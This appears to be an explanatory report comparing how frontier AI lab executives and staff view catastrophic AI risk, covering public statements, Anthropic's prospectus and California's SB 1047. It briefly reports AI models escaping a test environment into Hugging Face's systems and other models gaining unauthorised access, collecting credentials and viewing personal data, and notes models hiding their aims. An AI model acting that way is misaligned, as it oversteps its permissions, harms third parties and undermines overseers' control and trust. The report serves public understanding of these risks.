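# How leaders and technical staff at frontier AI labs differ on catastrophic risk

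## What counts as a risk view, and where pressure could act on it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Many of their leaders and employees think AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Yet people at the same company sometimes take different public positions on that risk, even with access to much the same systems. In September 2024, around 120 current and former lab employees backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024).

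Insiders also disagree about which group worries more. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Two months later, several employees of frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

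Part of that conflict may come from the word "senior", which can describe a veteran researcher who isn't an executive. Marks and the employees who spoke to Mills could therefore both be right. Here, leadership means chief executives, presidents, founders in executive posts and chief scientists, and technical staff means researchers and engineers below that level, including team leads.

Job titles do not settle who counts as a leader and who counts as technical staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a list of signatories copied from a petition by lab employees in July 2026. The list includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders, one of whom, Chris Olah, leads a research team. It also includes hundreds of engineers and researchers, and one person whose title is "Member of Technical Staff (Manager)".

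### Estimates, statements and positions

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains two technical ideas behind much of the worry. Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building more capable successors. The two compound each other, since a misaligned system that designs the next one could pass on the fault before any human notices. Some people worry more about misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon.

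A *risk estimate* is what a person privately believes about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Insiders often express it as p(doom), an informal term for the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. There is no standard method for calculating it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each figure depends on a person's own judgment of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the number at 10–20% and says that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

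People also differ on which outcomes they count. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. These figures overlap, but the chief executive and the researcher may not agree, because Amodei's figure, at least as Axios gives it, has no deadline and could cover much besides extinction.

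A *risk statement* is what a person says about the danger to a given audience. In the same week, an executive can make different statements to a Senate committee, to investors and to the company's own safety team. A *policy position* is a person's or company's stance on what to do about the risk, such as supporting or opposing a bill.

Suppose two colleagues at a lab, Ines and Tomas, both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. A bill would require labs to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Ines supports it because she thinks the tests would catch some dangerous models and lower the risk to 8%. Tomas opposes it because he thinks it would slow the careful labs and let a reckless one take the lead, raising the risk to 11%. A third colleague, Priya, puts the risk at only 1%, but she also supports the bill because she thinks the tests are cheap and would halve that risk.

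Let p₀ be the risk without the bill and p₁ the risk with it. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is the cost of the bill, then someone who cares only about these quantities will support the bill when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The *level* of risk, p₀, appears only as part of the reduction in risk that the person expects from the bill. Tomas expects the bill to increase the risk, so he would oppose it even if he put p₀ at 40%. Priya expects a reduction of half a percentage point, compared with two points for Ines, but that is enough for her to support the bill if C is small.

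The signers of Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, but they disagreed about the risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that humanity might not survive, while Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to pace development could do more harm than good. The Decoder also pointed out, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, that signing did not mean agreement. A signature on a petition or a bill is therefore weak evidence of the signer's p(doom). Similarly, a company's opposition to a bill is only weak evidence that its leaders think the risk is small.

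### Where pressure can act

Money, status and loyalty could affect a person's belief, what that person says, or what the company does.

The effect on belief is the hardest to see, because people who engage in motivated reasoning don't notice that their interests are influencing what they believe. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), proposes that people who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and combine these into a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer. Someone who wants to expect academic success, for instance, recalls more past successes than failures. The search feels fair to them, and Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. But people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong contrary evidence often forces them to give way.

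That limit probably applies less strongly to p(doom) than to most engineering judgments. A programmer cannot easily believe that a program runs when it keeps crashing, but there is no record of past AI extinctions against which to check an estimate of 1% or 50%. Staff have something at stake as well as executives, since they hold shares too, and a safety researcher's career makes more sense if the danger is real.

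Kunda reviewed experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before seeing the evidence. Learning of it after seeing the evidence but before giving a judgment did not reduce bias. If this carries over to AI, questions from a Senate committee will do little to correct a view that an executive formed years earlier.

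Pressure can also change what people say without changing what they believe. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social or material pressure. Kuran noted that people who hide a preference often have to hide what they know as well. For example, a manager who publicly defends a launch date may need to keep quiet about the test results that make her doubt it. Pressure can also lead people to overstate their worry. At a lab where most people are frightened, an engineer who is not might exaggerate his fear to fit in.

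Anonymity is the usual way to look for falsification. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the petition, 267 withheld their names. Some may have feared their employer and others may only have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, but they evidently saw some downside to being quoted by name, even though the list included chief scientists and a chief executive.

The company's position can differ from what anyone there privately thinks, because executives, lawyers, lobbyists, directors and investors all have a say in it. When Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in protest in September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. A share sale gives a company reasons to keep releasing products. It also legally requires the company to tell investors about risks, and Nolan observed that these might have to include existential ones. A company preparing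 a share sale could therefore lobby less strongly for safety while describing the risks more strongly in its prospectus.

Hiring and departures determine whose views are present at a lab. If two of ten researchers put the risk at 50% and the other eight put it at 5%, their average is 14%. If the two most worried resign, the average drops to 5%, though nobody has changed their mind. Coxon's departure removed one worried person from Anthropic, and Coxon urged others at the labs to consider whether to keep their heads down.

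Recruitment may matter more than resignations, because people who think the work is indefensible never apply, while a lab with a reputation for caution attracts applicants who already worry about risk. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway. This is one person's impression, and he spent only four months at Anthropic. If he is right, though, pooling the two companies when comparing leaders with staff could make a difference between employers look like a difference between ranks.

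### Five explanations of an apparent split

One possible explanation is preference falsification, meaning that executives privately agree with their worried staff but say less. If so, executives should sound more alarmed in private messages than in speeches, an anonymous survey should find little gap between them and their staff, and those who step down should start to sound more like the researchers. Marks's remark about seniority fits this explanation, although he was giving an impression and offered no count. The explanation may fit 2024 better than late 2026, when some leaders were saying a great deal about the risk. Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and colleagues had warned that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase, days before Hubinger and Marks spoke up.

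*Executives' own beliefs have shifted.* Anonymity would then make no difference to what executives say, since they aren't hiding anything, and their private estimates of risk should have fallen as the company grew more valuable. But those estimates might also have fallen for good reasons, if AI systems turned out to be easier to control than an executive had feared. Kunda recounts a similar problem in psychology, where critics in the 1970s showed that every demonstration of motivated reasoning could also be read as ordinary inference from prior beliefs. The best test is to compare people who saw the same evidence but had different amounts of money at stake. If only those with large shareholdings became less worried, the evidence alone is unlikely to be the reason.

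Executives who spend their time raising money could also become less concerned about catastrophe because they lose touch with safety research, even if they have no wish to believe that things are fine. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

*Executives overstate the risk, for attention or for favourable rules.* David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made this charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", which means using alarm to obtain rules that suit an established firm and burden its smaller rivals. Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. The day before, in the essay *Technological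 Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged people to master their fears of it. If Sacks is right, executives should be calmer in private than in public, the rules they ask for should burden their rivals more than themselves, and people with nothing to gain from alarm should be less alarmed.

Coxon's case does not fit that last prediction well. He left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested and insisted that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt", as Axios reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still held equity in OpenAI, and an engineer's sincerity does not show that a chief executive is sincere. But his case is evidence against the strong version of the charge, that nobody at the labs believes any of the warnings about risk.

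*The two groups agree about the risk and differ about policy.* They would be in the position of Ines and Tomas, and competition is the obvious reason. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow and that slowing alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, every lab would rather all slow than all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. An executive who shares a researcher's 10% estimate can therefore refuse to pause alone and still sign a request for a pause that binds everyone.

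If this explanation is right, leaders and staff should privately give similar estimates of the risk, and arguments inside the companies should be about China, rival labs and enforcement. The split should also narrow when a proposal covers all competitors at once, as it did with Pacing the Frontier. The employees who told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety had a less charitable explanation. Outsiders can't tell from a lab's decision to keep building whether its leaders fear a reckless rival or poor quarterly results, so a better test is how they respond to a binding rule that would cost every lab money.

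*If the staff who speak are unusually worried*, letters and resignations would overstate how worried employees are in general. A survey of a lab's whole workforce should then produce lower risk estimates than its letter-writers give, and signers should come disproportionately from safety teams. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask that compares signatures on Pacing the Frontier with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

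Those percentages are low enough that most employees could be unworried, but they do not show that most are. Some employees will have missed the petition in its first days, or agreed with it but not wanted the attention. The signers also included recruiters and sales staff, which suggests the worry was not confined to safety researchers. Executives also choose whether to speak. Hardly anyone from xAI signed, which could mean that its leaders and engineers are unworried, dislike petitions, or think it unwise to sign this one.

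## What executives have said in public about catastrophic risk

Before either of them ran a company that built AI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk warned that it could wipe out humanity. Since then they, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have talked about the danger to senators, journalists, investors and readers of their essays. Executives' public statements mainly show how they talk to outsiders, because what they tell their staff mostly becomes public through leaks.

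### Altman from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line beside similar warnings from Musk and Amodei. Altman thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster but doubted that it would kill everyone. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. He had no AI product to promote at the time, because OpenAI did not exist until that December.

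At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 line back to Altman, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. After another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman told the senators that the industry could do significant harm to the world and that the technology could "go quite wrong". This was milder than what he had written in 2015. He also proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

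By May 2025 Sam Altman had changed his position on licensing, at least in public. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. But he still mentioned the danger. The next month, in an upbeat essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, he put solving alignment first on his list of things to do.

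OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". That month he also backed independent auditors and shared safety standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

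In an interview with the *New York Times* on 18 November, Altman said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on AI's risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Altman and Brockman nevertheless signed a joint proposal twelve days later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

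Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had a week earlier suggested using perplexity to measure such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, while a better model that gave each a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Labs could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had met a safety standard.

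Critics objected to both the measure and the limits. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the original, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal's "evolving limits" a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point if the labs decide when to move the threshold, but the limits could be a real restriction if an outside body decided.

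### Two joint warnings

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's first Senate appearance, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit. They called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that hundreds of others signed, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The organisers said they wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show people how many others took them seriously.

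Signing committed the executives to little, because the statement proposed no rules. An open letter two months earlier had called for labs to stop developing more powerful systems for six months. Musk signed that letter, but the heads of the leading labs did not. This could mean executives will endorse a warning only when it requires nothing of them. It could also mean they shared the worry but thought a pause was a bad remedy, as many critics did at the time. Musk's signature is a poor guide to his conduct, since he launched xAI that July.

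Nobody from Meta signed the extinction statement. But in June 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, signed an open letter about bioweapons with Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman. They warned that AI could help people develop such weapons and called for more safeguards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column.

Executives may find it easier to agree publicly about bioweapons than about misalignment. The bioweapons threat comes from terrorists or hostile states, and the labs can offer their own safeguards as part of the answer. Warning about misalignment means saying that their own product may act against them. But convenience probably doesn't fully explain the letter's topic. Axios had privately asked nearly every AI leader it met what worried them most, and almost all of them named a killer pathogen. The columnists thought these leaders said much the same in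 public, "in more careful ways". This is weak evidence about whether leaders hide their real views, because they may be guarded with a journalist even in private.

### Amodei's estimates and essays

Amodei has given more detail about the risk than any other lab chief. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could let many more people carry out a large biological attack. In a podcast that autumn he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25% (quoted by Scher and colleagues). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this as his probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's wording also covers lesser catastrophes. At an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, Amodei gave a figure of 25%, the top of his earlier range.

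Amodei published a 38-page warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it (quoted from an advance copy in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But he also told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is certain and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk. By June he was complaining about how slowly governments were moving. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

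In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that he also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet.

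Amodei opposed the 2023 call for a pause. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he still thought that call was premature, because the models of 2023 could not deceive people or act as coherent agents, and studying their alignment had felt like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his position because AI had since begun to speed up the building of better AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and because of the Hugging Face break-in.

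In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. This makes his percentage harder to interpret. For example, if careful development carried a 5% risk and reckless development 40%, someone who thought the two equally likely would give an overall figure of 22.5%, even though neither path carries that risk.

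This is a reasonable way to think about a risk that people can influence. It also gives a lab that considers itself careful a reason to keep building, since its presence might reduce the risk. An executive engaged in motivated reasoning would find the same view attractive.

### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Hassabis has been more consistent than Altman, though less specific than Amodei. In October 2023, shortly before a global AI safety summit in Britain, he told *The Guardian* that the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change. When Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom) on a podcast in 2025, he declined to give a number because it would imply more precision than anyone has, but he said the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. An executive who declines to give a number may be more careful than one who says 20%, and is not necessarily less worried.

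Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" in a speech to American state governors in 2017. He has since put his p(doom) at around 20%. Scher and colleagues report that he explains his decision to build AI anyway by saying it would happen even without him. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would reason this way, but someone who simply wanted to build AI could give the same explanation.

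For years, Mark Zuckerberg dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe. In a 2017 Facebook broadcast, he called people who drummed up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025, he announced that Meta was pursuing superintelligence, and wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He stopped well short of predicting catastrophe, but he was more guarded than in 2017, when Meta was much further from building superintelligence.

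### What Anthropic told investors

Executives can usually describe AI risk however they like, but a prospectus carries legal liability. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The executives and directors who sign it can be liable too. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every serious risk and little reason to worry about including too many, since investors are unlikely to sue a company like Anthropic for warning of a catastrophe that never happens.

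Anthropic warned in its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused or weaponised them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to Nolan. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could weaken that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Models were also getting better at hiding their aims, so the company might become worse at measuring their alignment. The harm from a single accident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

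Some of Anthropic's warnings to investors describe events that had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them collected credentials, changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its success depended on building the best models, and that capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

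Anthropic's risk section had about 69,800 words, and Meta's had 15,600. Length is a poor measure of alarm, though, since the section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400. SpaceX is a better comparison because it owns xAI and went public earlier in 2026. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors for SpaceX and 93 for Anthropic. Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Musk and Amodei have given similar odds of catastrophe and their companies faced the same disclosure law, so the law alone cannot explain why Anthropic wrote so much about extinction. Amodei's public warnings may have made the subject hard for his lawyers to leave out.

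In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic had to explain how a disaster might hurt shareholders, and it repeatedly warned that safety failures "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. This is a fair criticism of what the law requires, but it does not show that Anthropic was hiding anything. Risk factors don't normally include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the filing implies a higher or lower risk than Amodei's 10–25% estimate.

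The prospectus and Amodei's speeches differ most in how much reassurance they offer. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he promised at the Nasdaq exchange to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added, as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In an amended prospectus, the company told investors there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate. Anti-fraud law also covers speeches, but courts tend to dismiss broad promises like Amodei's as puffery. He may have meant what he said, but his lawyers would not have let him write it as a guarantee.

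### Do executives play the risk down?

If commercial pressure makes executives play down the risk, the company closest to selling shares should sound the calmest, and for part of 2026 it did. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work.

The contrast appeared again shortly before Anthropic published its prospectus. OpenAI said its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and limited the model's most powerful abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic advertised new models that would interrupt users less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI was further from its own share sale, which Altman had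 said in September the company was delaying.

Anthropic had an innocent reason for the second change, since customers had complained that its safeguards blocked legitimate requests. OpenAI also had worse news to respond to, because its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Caution can also be good for business. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, some of the pressure on Altman came from staff, and it pushed him towards saying more about the risk.

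Altman's reversal on licensing fits the claim better. He proposed it in 2023 and opposed something very similar in 2025, when OpenAI was a much bigger business. But this was a change in his policy position, and his risk estimate could have stayed the same.

Amodei's public statements in the autumn of 2026 are hard to explain if money simply makes executives quieter about risk. He called for slower progress ten weeks before Anthropic's share sale, the largest in history. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him saying on the day of the listing that the company's "most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". By that afternoon his fortune had risen from about $14 billion to $22.7 billion. The founders also have some formal protection from shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company they control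 has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the law requires Anthropic to balance profit against its public mission. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School pointed out to NPR that the share price can still fall when a company makes a safe but costly decision.

Executives of companies preparing to sell shares seem willing to say alarming things about AI in general but are reassuring about their own companies. Amodei, for example, told the Nasdaq audience that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

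In an interview with CNBC that day, he said AI progress was like going from 60 miles an hour to 200, and that Anthropic would perhaps drive at 90 and use the rest of its surplus to build the model properly. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be about 120 miles an hour if last year's speed was 60.

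### Do they exaggerate it?

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued the opposite. He has said that any p(doom) is a wild guess, but that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. Both men had interests at stake. Meta let anyone download its models for free, and a strict licensing system could have ended that. Zuckerberg, also at Meta, had been impatient with doomsday talk in 2017, though the company had no open language models to protect then.

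Some critics think the warnings are useful as advertising. Customers who find AI terrifying may prefer to buy it from whichever company sounds most responsible. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". Anthropic's founders also told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The warnings could help sell Anthropic's products and still be sincere.

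Other critics worry that the leading labs will use regulation to hold back smaller rivals. Their best example is Altman's 2023 licensing plan, since OpenAI could afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a start-up could. But he later argued against government approval, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to capture the regulator. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal fits the charge even less well, because a ceiling on capability would restrict the leading labs first and give smaller rivals time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if they set the ceiling above their own models and used the safety requirements to slow their rivals.

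Altman wrote his gravest warning before OpenAI existed. Hinton signed the extinction statement just after leaving Google, and his fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, was a university professor. Amodei writes that Anthropic argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype" or of regulatory capture. He also warns against doomerism, which would be odd if he wanted to frighten people as much as possible, though moderation can make a warning more persuasive.

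A *Saturday Night Live* sketch in September 2026 had a parody of Amodei say of the AI companies, "We do not condone what we are doing." Another line from the sketch, "I urge you to urge me to stop," appeared on a protester's sign outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing.

A third complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Critics made this complaint about the pause letter in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can deal with several risks at once. That is true, but executives still choose which risks to emphasise. An executive who talks mostly about future superintelligence might be sincere and still avoid awkward questions about the product on sale today.

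### Why the tone changed

These claims are harder to judge because new evidence and new incentives usually arrived at the same time.

| Change | New evidence | New audience or incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Altman goes from proposing licences (2023) to opposing prior approval (2025) | DeepSeek and other Chinese labs had narrowed the gap | A Senate committee whose chairman wanted lighter rules; a much larger business |
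| OpenAI pauses some work (August 2026) | The Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Safety staff leaving; a planned share sale |
| Amodei calls for slower progress (September 2026) | AI speeding up AI research; the same break-in | Jacob Coxon's public resignation days earlier; an approaching share sale |
| Anthropic warns investors of existential risk (October 2026) | Its own models had entered outside systems | Investors who could sue over an omission |
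| Meta goes from no signers (2023) to a senior one (2026) | More capable models | A new AI chief; a letter about misuse instead of extinction |

In his September essay, Amodei gave two factual reasons for changing his mind, and outsiders can check both. The Hugging Face attack happened, and METR's finding in November supports his claim that AI is speeding up AI research. But the same facts were largely available in mid-August, when Anthropic said it didn't need to pause. Coxon resigned between that statement and the essay. Huamani describes the essay as a response to the resignation, which suggests that a junior employee's public criticism affected at least the timing of the chief executive's statement.

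It is still unclear what Amodei believed in August. He might already have wanted to slow down and been waiting for the right moment. He might have become more frightened as he read about the break-in over the following weeks. Or he might have believed throughout that Anthropic could manage its own models but that the industry was going too fast, in which case his August and September statements do not conflict.

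## Employees and companies on opposite sides of AI laws: SB 1047 and after

Executives can warn about AI at little cost to their companies, but a law based on those warnings could be expensive. In 2024 California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety measures that the leading labs had already promised to take, and the state could have enforced them in court. Several labs opposed the bill, but some of their employees asked the governor to sign it.

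### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some versions of those models that were fine-tuned (trained further on new data) at high cost.

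The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill dealt with misalignment as well as misuse, because it also counted harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime.

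SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for critical harms. They would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Each developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

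If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For later violations, the limit rose to 30%. A lab that had spent $200 million on computing could owe up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, plus damages. In deciding whether the lab had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was, whether the lab had followed it, and how it compared with similar labs' protocols.

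The section on whistleblowers affected employees more directly. It would have barred a lab from blocking or punishing employee reports to the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the lab had broken no law. The protection would also have covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. Labs would have had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

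Lawmakers expanded SB 1047's whistleblower protections after more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for better protection in June, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The employees had complained that existing law focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved legal activity. Researchers could therefore want SB 1047 to protect them from their employers, whatever they thought about human extinction.

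The state Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

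### What the companies told lawmakers

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the company supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely, but that the federal government rather than the states should regulate them (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that federal agencies had the expertise on weapons of mass destruction and that states would compete with them for a small pool of experts. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken America's lead over China. He accepted that states could legislate on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

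Kwon listed federal measures that OpenAI supported, including a bill to back the new US AI Safety Institute, but he did not propose any changes to SB 1047. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Meta objected to the contents of SB 1047. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. He also thought the bill placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release their models openly. Meta released its Llama models this way. People had downloaded them more than 300 million times, and Meta could not easily control how they used their copies. The final bill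 partly addressed this concern, as it required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled but not other copies.

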